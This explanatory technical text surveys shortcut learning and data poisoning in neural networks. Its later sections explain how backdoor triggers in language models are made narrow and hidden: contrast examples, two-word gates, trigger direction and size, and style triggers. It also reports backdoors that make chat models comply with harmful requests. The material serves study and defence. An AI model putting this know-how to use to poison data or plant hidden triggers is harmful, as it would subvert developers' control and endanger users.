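*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape and position therefore identified the pictures equally well, and nothing in the data indicated which rule the designers wanted. The network did well on new pictures arranged in the same way. When the researchers changed the positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned where the shapes were instead of what they looked like.

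In one real case, a model seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but did poorly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, and used that to predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

The update rule for logistic regression suggests one reason for such failures. Once a cue predicts the training labels well, y − q is close to zero for every example, so further training barely changes the weights on the other features. Geirhos and colleagues similarly argue that cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

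*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures how simple a feature is by counting the straight pieces in the boundary that best separates the classes using that feature. A feature that needs one straight piece is simpler than one that needs four. In one experiment, each picture had a handwritten digit in one half and a vehicle in the other. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The network did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the digits among the pictures, but its performance didn't change when they shuffled the vehicles, so it was using only the digits.

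This preference can even lower accuracy on ordinary test data. In a synthetic dataset where the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy and more complex features allowed 100%, networks still relied on the simple one. Neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately difficult inputs reliably solved the problem.

These experiments used artificial data, where it is clear what counts as a feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that there is no general definition of a feature, and they give one for networks with a single hidden layer. Simplicity also doesn't fully explain why models learn shortcuts. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that models sometimes learn a shortcut that is no easier than the intended solution, and tend to do so when the relevant features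 are noisier than the spurious ones.

A fixed string is about as simple as a feature can be, since a text either contains it or doesn't. But the string appears in only a small share of the training data, whereas every one of Shah's pictures contained a digit. The model still needs the real features to classify the other examples, so it learns both. The string overrides the real features only when it is present, which is why a backdoored model can remain accurate on clean inputs.

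### Invisible cues that make images useless for training

If a simple cue appears in every training example, the model may learn almost nothing else. Some researchers use this to stop companies from training on people's photographs without permission. They make changes to the pictures that are too faint to see, and a model trained on the altered pictures does badly on normal ones. This is an attack on availability, as described in the previous section.

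Researchers have found several quite different ways to compute such changes. One makes the training loss as small as possible, so that little is left to learn. Another uses adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to fool a trained model. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for what these methods have in common.

Researchers isolated the faint changes that five poisoning methods add to pictures and labeled each change with its picture's class. A linear model, which can only draw straight boundaries, found these changes much easier to sort by class than clean pictures. Its training accuracy was 100% on the changes from four of the methods and 91.5% on those from the fifth, compared with 49.9% on clean pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

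To test whether this caused the damage, they generated random patterns that were easy to separate by class, without using the pictures or a trained model. They added the patterns to all the training pictures at a strength of roughly 6 on a brightness scale of 255. A standard image network then scored 13.54% on clean test pictures, compared with 94.69% after normal training and 10% for guessing. Accuracy also fell from 96.2% to 8.0% on pictures of house numbers and from 79.7% to 11.0% on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large photo collection. Generating the patterns took a few seconds, whereas earlier methods often needed hours or days.

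Easily separable changes are therefore enough to spoil the data, but *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) reports that changes without this property can also work. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) proves that in certain cases the altered images themselves are linearly separable, which gives a defender a way to detect them.

The effect depends heavily on how much of the data carries a pattern. When Yu and colleagues altered a random 80% of the pictures, the network reached 86.3% accuracy, almost the same as the 86.5% it reached when trained on only the clean 20%. The network learned almost nothing from the altered pictures, but they did not cancel what it learned from the clean ones. When they altered every picture in only one of the ten classes, accuracy fell to 2.7% on that class and remained at 94.7% on the other nine.

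Poisoning with faint patterns and planting a backdoor both exploit a model's tendency to learn spurious cues, but they make it fail under opposite conditions. The faint patterns are present during training and missing afterwards, so the model fails on ordinary inputs. With a backdoor, most training examples lack the cue, and the model fails when someone adds it later.

### Agents that search the web to solve maths problems

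Models can learn to follow an irrelevant cue even when every training example is correct. In *Spurious Tool Use* (September 2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained an AI agent that could search the web or run Python code. They used 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 maths problems, for which code is useful. They attached an irrelevant cue, such as a tag resembling a web index entry, to every factual question. They trained the agent with reinforcement learning and rewarded only correct final answers.

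They then added the same cue, an index tag, to maths problems. With the tag present, the share of problems on which the agent searched the web rose from 0.9% to 40.1% on a school-level set and from 2.7% to 22.6% on harder problems. An agent trained without the cue hardly reacted to it.

Tests of the final answers could easily miss this, because the agent could search, ignore the results and still solve the problem. Accuracy on the school-level problems was 83.0% with the index tag and 84.4% without it. Another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, did more harm. Accuracy was 81.6% with that cue and 93.4% without it.

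When the researchers instead attached code-related cues to the maths problems, the agent did not learn to run code whenever it saw them. They think this is because the agent never got better at the maths. Its accuracy on those problems stayed at about 45% to 50% during training, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. This fits how reinforcement learning works, since the agent attempts each question several times and training makes the actions in the more successful attempts more likely. If searching leads to better answers and every such question carries the cue, training strengthens the link between the cue and searching. If running code doesn't improve the answers, training doesn't consistently reinforce running code when the cue is present.

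The meaning of the cue also mattered. Code-related cues on factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points, although the agent had learned to search well. The effect also depended on how often the cue accompanied questions suited to search. For the formatting cue on the harder maths problems, the effect was 21.7 points when this was always the case, 11.7 points at 80%, and zero at 70%. The update rule for logistic regression has no such threshold, and the researchers ran each setting only once, on one 7-billion-parameter model, so the exact cut-off and some of the differences between cues could be partly chance.

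The researchers removed the effect by having another model judge whether each tool call was necessary and subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. The cue then changed the search rate by at most 0.3 points. This worked because they already suspected which decision was going wrong and could tie the reward directly to it.

### What an attacker adds

A model learns planted and accidental cues in the same way, as it did with the bank's name and "lottery", but an attacker can choose the planted cue.

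An accidental cue usually has to be fairly common in the training data to have much effect, so it tends to turn up in ordinary use as well. For example, a model that has learned to recognize cows by the grass around them will eventually be shown a cow on a beach. An attacker can choose a cue that never appears in clean data, so ordinary use is unlikely to reveal it, and adding more clean data of the usual kind doesn't dilute the correlation. The attacker also chooses the outcome. The agent's unnecessary searches mostly wasted time, but an attacker who controlled the training examples could try to link the cue to a more harmful action.

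The attacker also chooses when the model fails. The pneumonia model failed on scans from a new hospital, which a careful developer can test for in advance. With a backdoor, the attacker can wait to present the trigger until the model has passed its tests and is in use.

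## How a model overfits to individual false examples

In the last section, the model gave weight to a made-up word because 100 poisoned messages contained it. A model can also learn a single false example that shares no cue with any other. This is overfitting in the narrow sense, and a large model can do it while leaving nearly all its other answers unchanged.

### One false example in 10,000 dimensions

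Take a linear model that multiplies each of d = 10,000 input values by a weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = w · x = Σ w_j · x_j

Every input value is +1 or −1, chosen at random, and the sign of f(x) is the model's answer. Suppose the model correctly outputs +1 for an input x0, but an attacker adds x0 to the training data with the label −1. To fit this example, training must lower the output at x0 by 2. The smallest change to the weights that does this is

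Δw = −2 · x0 / d

This works because x0 · x0 = d. Each weight moves by only 0.0002. Gradient descent on the squared error of this one example arrives at the same change, since every step moves the weights along x0. The output for any other input x then changes by

Δf(x) = −2 · (x0 · x) / d

The fraction (x0 · x)/d is the overlap between the two inputs, which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For an unrelated input, x0 · x is a sum of 10,000 random +1s and −1s, which is typically about √10,000 = 100 away from zero. The output therefore moves by about 0.02, far too little to turn +1 into a negative number. Even among a million unrelated inputs, the largest shift would be only about 0.1. But for a near-copy that matches x0 in 95% of its values, the overlap is 0.9 and the output moves by 1.8, from +1 to −0.8, so the model now gets the near-copy wrong too.

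The typical shift is 2/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, so it would be 0.2 with 100 dimensions and 1 with four.

The example also depends on generous assumptions. Real inputs have a lot in common, so two unrelated emails might overlap by 0.1, which would make the shift 0.2. Even a tiny shift could flip an output that was already close to zero. The effects of false examples also add up, and fitting 100 unrelated examples would typically move other outputs by about 0.2.

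Finally, the calculation allows the outputs on other training examples to change slightly. If the model must keep its outputs on n other random examples exactly the same, the typical shift on a new input grows to about 2/√(d − n). The shift is about 0.028 when n is 5,000 and 0.2 when n is 9,900. When n reaches 10,000, the model has no spare dimensions and can't fit the false example.

Neural networks are not linear, but they usually have enough capacity to memorize individual training examples. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, cites an experiment in which a standard network reached over 90% training accuracy on ImageNet after researchers had replaced every label with a random one. Because the labels followed no pattern, the network did no better than chance on new images.

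### Spare capacity and backdoors

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, define *memorisation capacity* to measure how much spare room a type of model has. It is the largest number of separate sets of inputs, none of which occur in ordinary data, to which that type of model could give any combination of answers while still agreeing with the correct classifier on ordinary data.

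For a linear model whose ordinary inputs vary in only s of d dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s. Suppose ordinary inputs use 9,000 of 10,000 dimensions and are always zero in the rest. A weight on one of the 1,000 unused dimensions then has no effect on ordinary predictions, so an attacker can use a nonzero value there as a trigger. If d is large enough compared with s, and the correct classifier separates the classes by a clear margin, a random direction works as a trigger with high probability, so the attacker doesn't need to know which dimensions are unused.

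Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor is possible if the capacity is at least 1, where capacity counts only sets of inputs that an allowed trigger can produce. The number of poisoned examples that is enough for the attack doesn't depend on the amount of clean data. With a capacity of k, the attacker can plant k triggers at once. If the capacity is 0, no attack can meet their definition of success.

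Some models have a capacity of 0, such as a linear classifier whose ordinary inputs fill a solid ball around the origin, leaving no direction unused. More flexible models can have a higher capacity even when ordinary inputs fill the whole input space. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct answer switches twice in that range. A model that can switch up to ten times has a capacity of at least four, because it can reverse its answer at four isolated points that random data will almost never hit.

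The proofs assume two classes, a trigger that never changes the correct answer, and a model type that can classify all the clean data perfectly. They also assume that the developer accepts any model with no training errors. A developer who also requires a margin around the decision boundary may notice that something is wrong. Manoj and Blum show that if the trigger is smaller than the margin, enough poison makes it impossible for a linear model to fit the training data with that margin.

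### Why models need to memorise rare examples

In this framework, removing spare capacity does no harm, because the model never needs it for ordinary data. In practice, a developer doesn't know in advance how much capacity ordinary data require, and Feldman shows why that is a serious problem.

He defines how strongly a model memorises a training example by comparing two training runs:

memorisation = P(correct fit when trained with the example) − P(correct fit when trained without it)

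"Correct fit" here means that the model gives the example's training label, whether or not that label is true. If the model gives that label 95% of the time when trained with the example and 10% of the time when trained without it, the example's memorisation score is 0.85. The false example in the linear model above has a score of 1.

Feldman treats data as a mixture of many small groups, such as one species of bird photographed from a particular angle. A few groups are common and many are rare, so many appear only once in a dataset of n examples. Some of these have a true frequency of about 1/n and will probably appear again, while others are too rare to be worth learning. A single example doesn't show which kind of group it came from, so a learner has to memorise both kinds to benefit from the first.

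Feldman calculates how much error a learner adds by not fitting such examples, using 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds of input, with each kind's frequency proportional to 1 divided by its rank. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and each of these that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its expected error. In a task with ten classes, a learner that guesses on these examples gets nine-tenths of them wrong. This adds 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, to an error of about 15% that no learner could avoid.

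The argument extends to some false labels. A learner should still memorise a mislabelled example if it is the only one of its kind and its label is the most plausible guess, but can ignore it if the data contain many correctly labelled examples of the same kind. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, concludes that during training a learner can't statistically distinguish mislabelled examples from useful examples of rare groups. An attacker who places a false example where clean data are sparse benefits from the same memorisation that makes the model accurate on rare inputs.

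Some experiments support this. In a later study with Chiyuan Zhang, Feldman found that removing memorised examples from image datasets lowered accuracy significantly. Differentially private training, which puts a mathematical limit on the influence of any single example, also reduces accuracy. In results Feldman cites, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on house numbers. This training also adds random noise, so the lack of memorisation may not explain the whole drop, but the errors fall mostly on unusual examples.

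*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further and argues that memorising rare features can help a model handle new combinations of them. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorising errors may hurt when many labels are wrong, and that theoretical results of this kind may not apply to typical datasets. Still, preventing memorisation would probably protect a model from some false examples only by making it worse on rare, genuine ones.

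### Poison with correct labels

An inspector could find the linear model's false example because its label is plainly wrong. *Poison Frogs!* (Shafahi et al., 2018) introduced a targeted attack without this weakness. Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify one photo of a cat as a dog. The attacker slightly alters some photos of dogs so that the network represents them internally much as it represents the cat. The altered photos still look like dogs and carry the label "dog".

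The last layer of such a network is usually a linear model on these internal features, so the earlier arithmetic roughly applies. An altered dog photo and the cat photo may look nothing alike to a person, but if their features overlap by 0.9, raising the altered photo's "dog" score by 2 also raises the cat photo's by 1.8.

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping and colleagues, 2021) matches gradient directions instead of features. The attacker slightly alters correctly labelled pictures so that training on them changes the model's parameters in much the same way as training on the target with the wrong label would.

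These attacks are not very reliable. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) point out that earlier methods such as Shafahi's, unlike *Witches' Brew*, required the victim's training to start from fixed parameters. They also estimate that attacks on networks trained from scratch need about 50 poisoned examples per target.

Jagielski and colleagues then ran *Witches' Brew* against 30 pictures at once, using 500 altered pictures, or 1% of CIFAR-10. When the researchers picked the targets at random from one class, the poisoned models misclassified 7.2% of them on average. When the targets came from a single cluster of similar pictures, the average was 13.4%, although the best of the 24 attempts reached 95.1%. Causing a model to misclassify 30 targets is harder than causing it to misclassify one, so these figures understate what the original attack can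 do to a single picture, but they show that success depends heavily on the choice of targets.

An older method, which estimates how changing one training example will affect a prediction, also had erratic results. One poisoned picture made a model misclassify all 30 dog photos in one randomly chosen set, but the average misclassification rate over the five most successful of ten sets was only 24%. Later research found that the method's estimates are unreliable in deep networks.

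### Attacks on a natural group of inputs

A targeted attack harms only the inputs the attacker already had. Jagielski and colleagues designed a *subpopulation attack* to make a model fail on a whole natural group of inputs, including members the attacker has never seen. Like the false medical claims described earlier, this attack needs no trigger.

The attacker in this design can't see the training data or the model's parameters and can only add examples, but they have other data of the same kind and usually know the model's architecture. They choose a group, either by known attributes such as age and education or by training their own network and clustering the examples it represents similarly. Then they add examples from that group with a wrong label. The researchers measured *target damage*, the loss of accuracy on new inputs from the group, and *collateral damage*, the loss on all other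 inputs.

The table shows results for groups found by clustering, with equal numbers of poisoned and real examples for each group. Damage is in percentage points.

| Task | Clean accuracy before the attack | Target damage, worst group | Target damage, mean of five worst groups | Mean collateral damage for those five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying CIFAR-10 pictures | 86.3% | 73.8 | 61.6 | 1.3 |
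| Classifying faces by gender | 96.3% | 50.0 | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| Judging film reviews | 91.3% | 20.4 | 12.9 | 0.5 |
| Predicting income from census data | 83.7% | 37.5 | 34.3 | 1.4 |

The attack on the worst-hit group of faces used only 29 poisoned examples, about 0.4% of a training set of 7,000. But the worst-hit groups were picked from as many as 100, and each has few test examples, so chance probably inflates the measured damage somewhat. The typical group was damaged less.

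Larger models were generally more vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, the mean damage to the five worst groups was 32.7 points for a small network and 61.6 for a large one. The researchers suggest that larger models learn more specific rules for each group, which fits the idea that spare capacity lets a model change one answer without disturbing the rest. Knowing the victim's architecture also helped the attacker a great deal. Damage fell to about 16 points when the attacker clustered the pictures with a different type of network.

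The groups can be socially meaningful. In the census data, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7% when the poisoned examples outnumbered the real ones two to one.

Existing defences gave uneven protection. One, TRIM, repeatedly discards the training examples with the highest loss. If a group contains 20 real examples and 30 false ones, the model may fit the false majority, and TRIM then deletes the real examples because they have the higher loss. Against the heaviest poisoning of the face data, TRIM removed all 48 points of damage to one group, but damage to another rose from 24 to 26. A second defence found every poisoned example in one test but also discarded so much clean data that damage fell only from 22.2 to 18.8 points.

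### When defence is impossible

Jagielski and colleagues prove that some learners can't resist a subpopulation attack. The theorem assumes that the data fall into k non-overlapping groups, and that the learner gives each group whichever of two labels is more common among that group's training examples.

The attacker adds a copy of the smallest group to the training data with every label reversed. Both labels are then equally common in that group, and nothing in the data shows which half is false, so the learner can do no better than guess at random on it. The smallest of k groups contains at most n/k of the n training examples, so n/k false examples are always enough, and often far fewer are needed. With 1,000 examples in five groups, n/k is 200, but if the smallest group makes up only 1% of the population, 20 false examples are enough with a probability of over 99%.

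The theorem doesn't cover defences that involve people. A developer could break the tie with carefully checked examples from the group, if they thought to collect them. Real networks also don't decide strictly group by group. Even with two poisoned examples for every real one, no group's accuracy fell to zero. Feldman's work shows that nearest-neighbour methods and some high-dimensional linear models behave roughly as the theorem requires, but the evidence for neural networks is only empirical.

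### Why some groups are easier to attack

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) tested far more groups with stronger attacks. They looked for the smallest amount of poison, relative to the size of the clean training set, that made a linear classifier misclassify at least half of a group. Their experiments covered 12,317 groups in artificial two-dimensional datasets and 2,736 groups in the census data.

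When the two classes overlapped heavily, nearly every group was easy to attack. In one such dataset, attacking the hardest group illustrated took poison equal to 3.5% of the clean data. The groups differed much more when the classes were well separated, and in one dataset the poison needed ranged from just over 5% to just under 36% of the clean data.

The best predictor of how much poison an attack needs was how much the loss on clean data has to rise for a model to misclassify the target group. An attack needs little poison if a model can misclassify the group and still fit the other data almost as well as before. It needs more if the group lies in the middle of other data with the same label, because moving the decision boundary past the group also causes errors on the data around it. The group's size and the clean model's accuracy on it were poor predictors on their own.

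It is therefore hard to guess from a description which groups are at risk. Rose and colleagues compared two groups of women in clerical jobs. The groups were similar in size, and the clean model classified both perfectly. Attacking the group with the relationship status "not in family" required poison equal to 7% of the clean data, or about 1,100 examples, while attacking the "unmarried" group required only 2%, or about 310.

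These amounts are much larger than the few dozen examples that worked against some groups in the earlier experiments. A linear model with few dimensions has limited capacity to treat one group differently from its neighbours, so the percentages are a better guide to which groups are vulnerable than to how much poisoned data a large network would need. A better attack might also succeed with less poisoned data.

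## How a trigger condition becomes narrow and specific

A memorised false example affects only one input and its close copies, but a backdoor has to work on every input that contains the trigger. It also has to stay inactive on other inputs, or ordinary users will activate it by accident. The model learns this limit from examples that resemble the poisoned ones but show normal behaviour.

### Examples that differ only in the trigger

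*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a harmless case in which researchers fine-tuned a small language model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?", often with a user's guess attached. In the clean examples, the answer was correct regardless of the guess. In the poisoned examples, an odd two-word phrase came before the question, and the answer agreed with the guess, right or wrong. After training, the model followed wrong guesses on nearly every test question that contained the phrase. Without the phrase, it answered about 88% of the questions correctly, as it would have without the poisoned examples.

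The questions, the guesses and the format were alike in both sets, so only the phrase predicted which kind of answer came next. If every poisoned question had been about Peru and every clean one about another country, the word "Peru" would have predicted the planted behaviour just as well as the phrase did. The model could then have learned either cue or a mixture of the two.

### A two-word trigger as a gate

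A trigger of two words needs more contrast than that. Let t1 be 1 if the input contains the first word and 0 if it doesn't, and let t2 do the same for the second word. A model could then decide whether to show the planted behaviour with the logistic function from the spam filter:

score = 6·t1 + 6·t2 − 9

probability of the planted behaviour = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

| Words in the input | Score | Probability of the planted behaviour | Training examples that hold it there |
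|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −9 | 0.0001 | Ordinary clean data |
| One of them | −3 | 0.05 | Normal answers to inputs with only one of the words |
| Both | 3 | 0.95 | Poisoned data |

This shape follows from the training data. Let w be the weight of each word and b the constant. Then b must be below zero to fit clean examples with neither word, b + w must be below zero to fit one-word examples with normal answers, and b + 2w must be above zero to fit the poisoned examples. The constant must therefore lie between −2w and −w. When w = 6, the range is −12 to −6, and −9 is its midpoint.

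Now take the one-word examples away. The gate

score = 3·t1 + 3·t2 − 3

fits the remaining data well, with a probability of 5% for neither word and 95% for both. But a single word now gives a score of 0, or 50%. Even 6·t1 − 3 fits, and it ignores the second word altogether.

With equal weights, one word always moves the score halfway from "neither" to "both", regardless of the contrast examples. Contrast examples push the constant down, and the poisoned examples push the weights up to compensate, until the halfway score is well within the normal range. Longer training tends to enlarge all three numbers in about the same ratio, which widens the gap between the probabilities for one word and for both. With weights of 12 and 12 and a constant of −18, one word gives a probability of 0.25% and both give 99.75%.

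This gate has no information about word order, so it treats "A B" and "B A" identically. A language model does have that information, but it learns to use it only if word order helps it fit the training data.

*Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) tested this with two trigger words, one in a prompt's instruction and the other in the text that the instruction applies to. When the training data contained only poisoned examples with the complete trigger, incomplete or misplaced triggers activated the backdoor very often in almost all the tests. Adding normal examples with just one of the words was not enough to fix this, because the model partly ignored the words' positions, so the researchers also added normal examples with the words in the wrong places. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs that provoked bad behaviour, can also make the model respond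 to its trigger more exactly, so developers might supply this kind of contrast by accident.

### Contrast that the clean data already contain

Clean data can also provide the near-misses unintentionally. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, a 2020 study of face recognition, used things people wear as triggers. A bandana made a poor trigger because more than half of 26 other accessories set off its backdoor over 50% of the time. Sunglasses seemed far more exact, because only one of the other pairs tested ever set off the backdoor.

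The reason was that three of the ten people in the clean training data wore ordinary eyeglasses. Their pictures had taught the model that wearing something around the eyes was not enough to trigger the backdoor. When the researchers removed those three people and trained again, all 15 test pairs of sunglasses triggered the backdoor every time, and the average success rate for the other 26 accessories rose above 50%. The new models also had fewer people to tell apart, which may explain a little of the increase but not most of it.

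A model trained on a rare cue, such as a made-up word, may well treat similar made-up words as the trigger too. No clean examples weaken the link between the word and the planted behavior, but none train the model to tell the word from similar ones either. An attacker who can only guess what the clean data contain can't be sure how exact the trigger will be.

### When a backdoor leaves clean predictions untouched

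The problem involves ordinary inputs as well as near-misses. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) shows when a poisoned model can remain as good as a clean one on inputs without the trigger.

This setting has two classes. The attacker picks a share ε of the training inputs, shifts each by the same vector η, and gives it the target label. The shift can be a faint square in the corner of an image, or a change in the features that a network computes from the input. The attack succeeds if, as the training set grows, the poisoned model's error on both clean and triggered inputs shrinks as fast as a clean model's error on clean inputs.

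For common loss functions such as the absolute error, their upper bounds simplify to

error on clean inputs ≤ (R + C·h) / (1 − ε)

error on triggered inputs ≤ (R + C·h) / ε

R is the model's error on the mixed data it trained on, and C is a constant. The important quantity is h, the probability that a clean input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from the average of its class, measured along the trigger's direction. If h is large, many clean inputs lie where the triggered ones are, and the model will confuse the two.

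Raising the poison rate ε loosens the bound on clean inputs and tightens the bound on triggered ones. At ε = 0.01, the bound on triggered inputs is 99 times as large as the bound on clean ones, so a low rate protects clean accuracy but guarantees little about the attack's success. The lower bounds that Wang and colleagues prove show the same tradeoff, so it isn't just an artefact of a loose estimate.

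Size and direction both act through h. Suppose the clean data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 along the trigger's direction. With a trigger of length 8, a quarter of the length is 2, and 4.6% of clean inputs lie at least that far out. Doubling the length to 16 cuts this to 0.006%. So does keeping the length at 8 and choosing a direction in which the clean data vary half as much. The best direction for an attacker is thus the one in which the clean data vary least. (The upper bounds also require the trigger to be long compared with the gap between the two classes in its direction. A trigger at right angles to the gap always meets this condition.)

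For data that follow a bell curve in every direction, and with a fixed poison rate, the trigger's squared length has to grow in proportion to ln n, where n is the number of training examples. More data requires a larger trigger because the standard of comparison is a clean model, which makes fewer errors when trained on more data, so the confusion that the trigger causes has to shrink too. The growth is slow, since going from a thousand examples to a million doubles ln n and makes the required trigger only about 1.4 times as long.

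If the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any size along that direction works. Such unused directions gave Manoj and Blum's linear models their spare capacity. Image data often have them too, which helps explain why changes too faint for people to see can still work as triggers.

Wang and colleagues checked the theory in a simulation with two overlapping clouds of points, 100 training examples and a poison rate of 20%. Longer triggers reduced errors on both clean and triggered inputs. Errors on triggered inputs were lowest when the trigger pointed in the direction in which the points varied least, at right angles to the line between the clouds. Clean accuracy depended less on the angle. On CIFAR-10, strengthening a square patch from 15 to 30 on a brightness scale of 255 raised the attack success rate from 87% to 99%, while clean accuracy rose from 90% to 93%.

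The theory is less informative about attacks on large language models, where a fixed number of poisoned documents can be a tiny share of the data. Wang and colleagues leave that case open but suspect the answer depends on the data and the learning algorithm. Their two error measures also don't cover phrases that resemble the trigger, so a model could do perfectly on both and still respond to every such phrase.

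### What happens when someone gets the trigger slightly wrong

In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted the phrase "James Bond" as a trigger in 150 examples and gave those examples the wrong label, for instance by marking a positive film review as negative. These examples made up 3% of the data they used to fine-tune a model with three billion parameters. The researchers then tested variations of the phrase on tasks that the model had not trained on.

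Some runs also included other two-word triggers, chosen because the model represents their words either much like "James" and "Bond" or less similarly. The table shows attack success rates. "Tom Jerry", a phrase with no link to the poison, had a rate of about 20%, which is how often the model made the same mistake anyway.

| Phrase in the test input | Only "James Bond" planted | Very similar triggers also planted | Less similar triggers also planted |
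|---|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 86.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| "James" alone | 42.7% | 70.9% | 43.0% |
| "Bond" alone | 40.8% | 51.8% | 44.8% |
| One word in between | 74.3% | 89.1% | 70.3% |
| 20 words in between | 43.7% | 86.4% | 45.7% |

When "James Bond" was the only planted trigger, either word alone produced about a third of the full phrase's effect over the baseline. Reversing the words also reduced success substantially, and replacing one with a similar word, as in "Jim Bond", left a weaker but noticeable effect. The training data included no deliberate near-misses to teach the model to respond only to the exact phrase.

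The simple gate fits these results only roughly. If "James" and "Bond" were separate cues whose scores add up, the single-word results would imply about 67% for the two together, regardless of the distance between them. The actual figure was 86.8% when they were adjacent and 43.7% when 20 words separated them, so the model had apparently learned something closer to a phrase than to a pair of words. The 67% is a rough estimate because it applies the formula to averages over many different inputs.

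Training on several similar triggers widened the condition. "James" alone then worked 70.9% of the time, and inserting 20 words between the parts of the trigger made almost no difference. The less similar triggers did not have this effect, so the extra poisoned data alone doesn't seem to explain it. Sivapiromrat and colleagues suggest that the model learns a region of similar phrases instead of memorising each one. This makes the trigger easier for an attacker to hide in a long text, but many more innocent texts will also set it off.

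A model can learn several dissimilar triggers without much interference between them. When three different names were planted together as triggers, each had a success rate within two percentage points of its rate when planted alone. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) describes models with eight backdoors, each triggered by its own sequence of three random words and each with its own effect, such as switching to French or writing in capitals.

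Some triggers are much less exact than "James Bond". *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined backdoors that make chat models comply with harmful requests. Moving the trigger to the beginning, middle or end of the prompt made little difference, and alternative words the researchers chose also worked. Perhaps the training data contained no examples of refusals to harmful requests with a different word added, so the models did not learn which added word mattered.

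### False activations on ordinary inputs

Longer triggers cause fewer false activations. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) tested 5,000 general-purpose queries and found false activation rates of 0.8% to 1.2% for one-word triggers, 0.2% to 0.3% for two-word triggers, and 0.1% to 0.2% for triggers of three to five words. These queries did not closely resemble the triggers, so the rates give little information about near-trigger accuracy, which the 2025 study of 250 poisoned documents measured.

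Even a false activation rate of 0.1% is high for a behaviour that is supposed to stay hidden. The earlier calculation, which gave a test of 100,000 prompts only a 1% chance of containing the trigger, assumed that the backdoor never fires without the trigger. At a 0.1% rate, the same test would produce about 100 false activations. Testers can therefore notice an imprecise backdoor long before anyone finds the trigger, provided that the planted behaviour looks different from an ordinary mistake.

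When a trigger condition can vary continuously, errors cluster near its boundary. *CIS-BA* (2025) used the spatial relation between two objects in a video as the trigger for an object detector. The backdoor still fired on 0.47% to 3.92% of frames that did not meet the condition. In the video the researchers examined more closely, both the false activations and the failed attacks occurred in frames very close to the condition's limits.

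### Kinds of trigger and the secrecy they allow

A rare trigger keeps a backdoor hidden from ordinary users, but the rarer the trigger, the more the attacker has to do to make it occur. Types of trigger differ in how they balance concealment against this effort.

A rare string can be the most exact trigger. Almost nobody types a random sequence of letters by chance, so users are unlikely to activate the backdoor by accident, although misspelled versions of the string may also work. But the attacker must get the string into the input, where it looks odd to anyone who reads it. It also looks odd in the training data, as He and colleagues found by counting words. An ordinary phrase such as "James Bond" attracts less attention, but anyone who asks about the films is likely to activate the backdoor.

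Combinations avoid some of this because each part can be common. If two words each occur in one prompt in a thousand, independently of each other, both occur together in one in a million. Words on the same subject appear together far more often, so combining them narrows the trigger less. *Lethe* (2025) uses "multi-trigger" for attacks that need all the parts at once, whereas Sivapiromrat and colleagues use it for several triggers that each work alone. The parts can also be a subject and a tone. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a backdoor activated only when a prompt was about Harry Potter and had the tone of an obsessive fan. A plain question about the title of the fourth book would not activate it. Someone who tests only one part at a time will probably see normal behaviour, unless the attacker neglected the contrast examples.

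Style triggers have no such clear boundary. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes an attack that rewrites texts in the style of the Bible or poetry, with a success rate above 90%. A sentence-structure trigger, of the kind He and colleagues tested, can make every poisoned text begin with a subordinate clause, such as one starting with "when". Neither trigger adds a strange word that an inspector could find. But people also quote scripture and begin sentences with "when" in ordinary writing, so accidental activations are likely. The attack stays hidden mainly because a victim who sees a wrong answer has no reason to blame the sentence structure.

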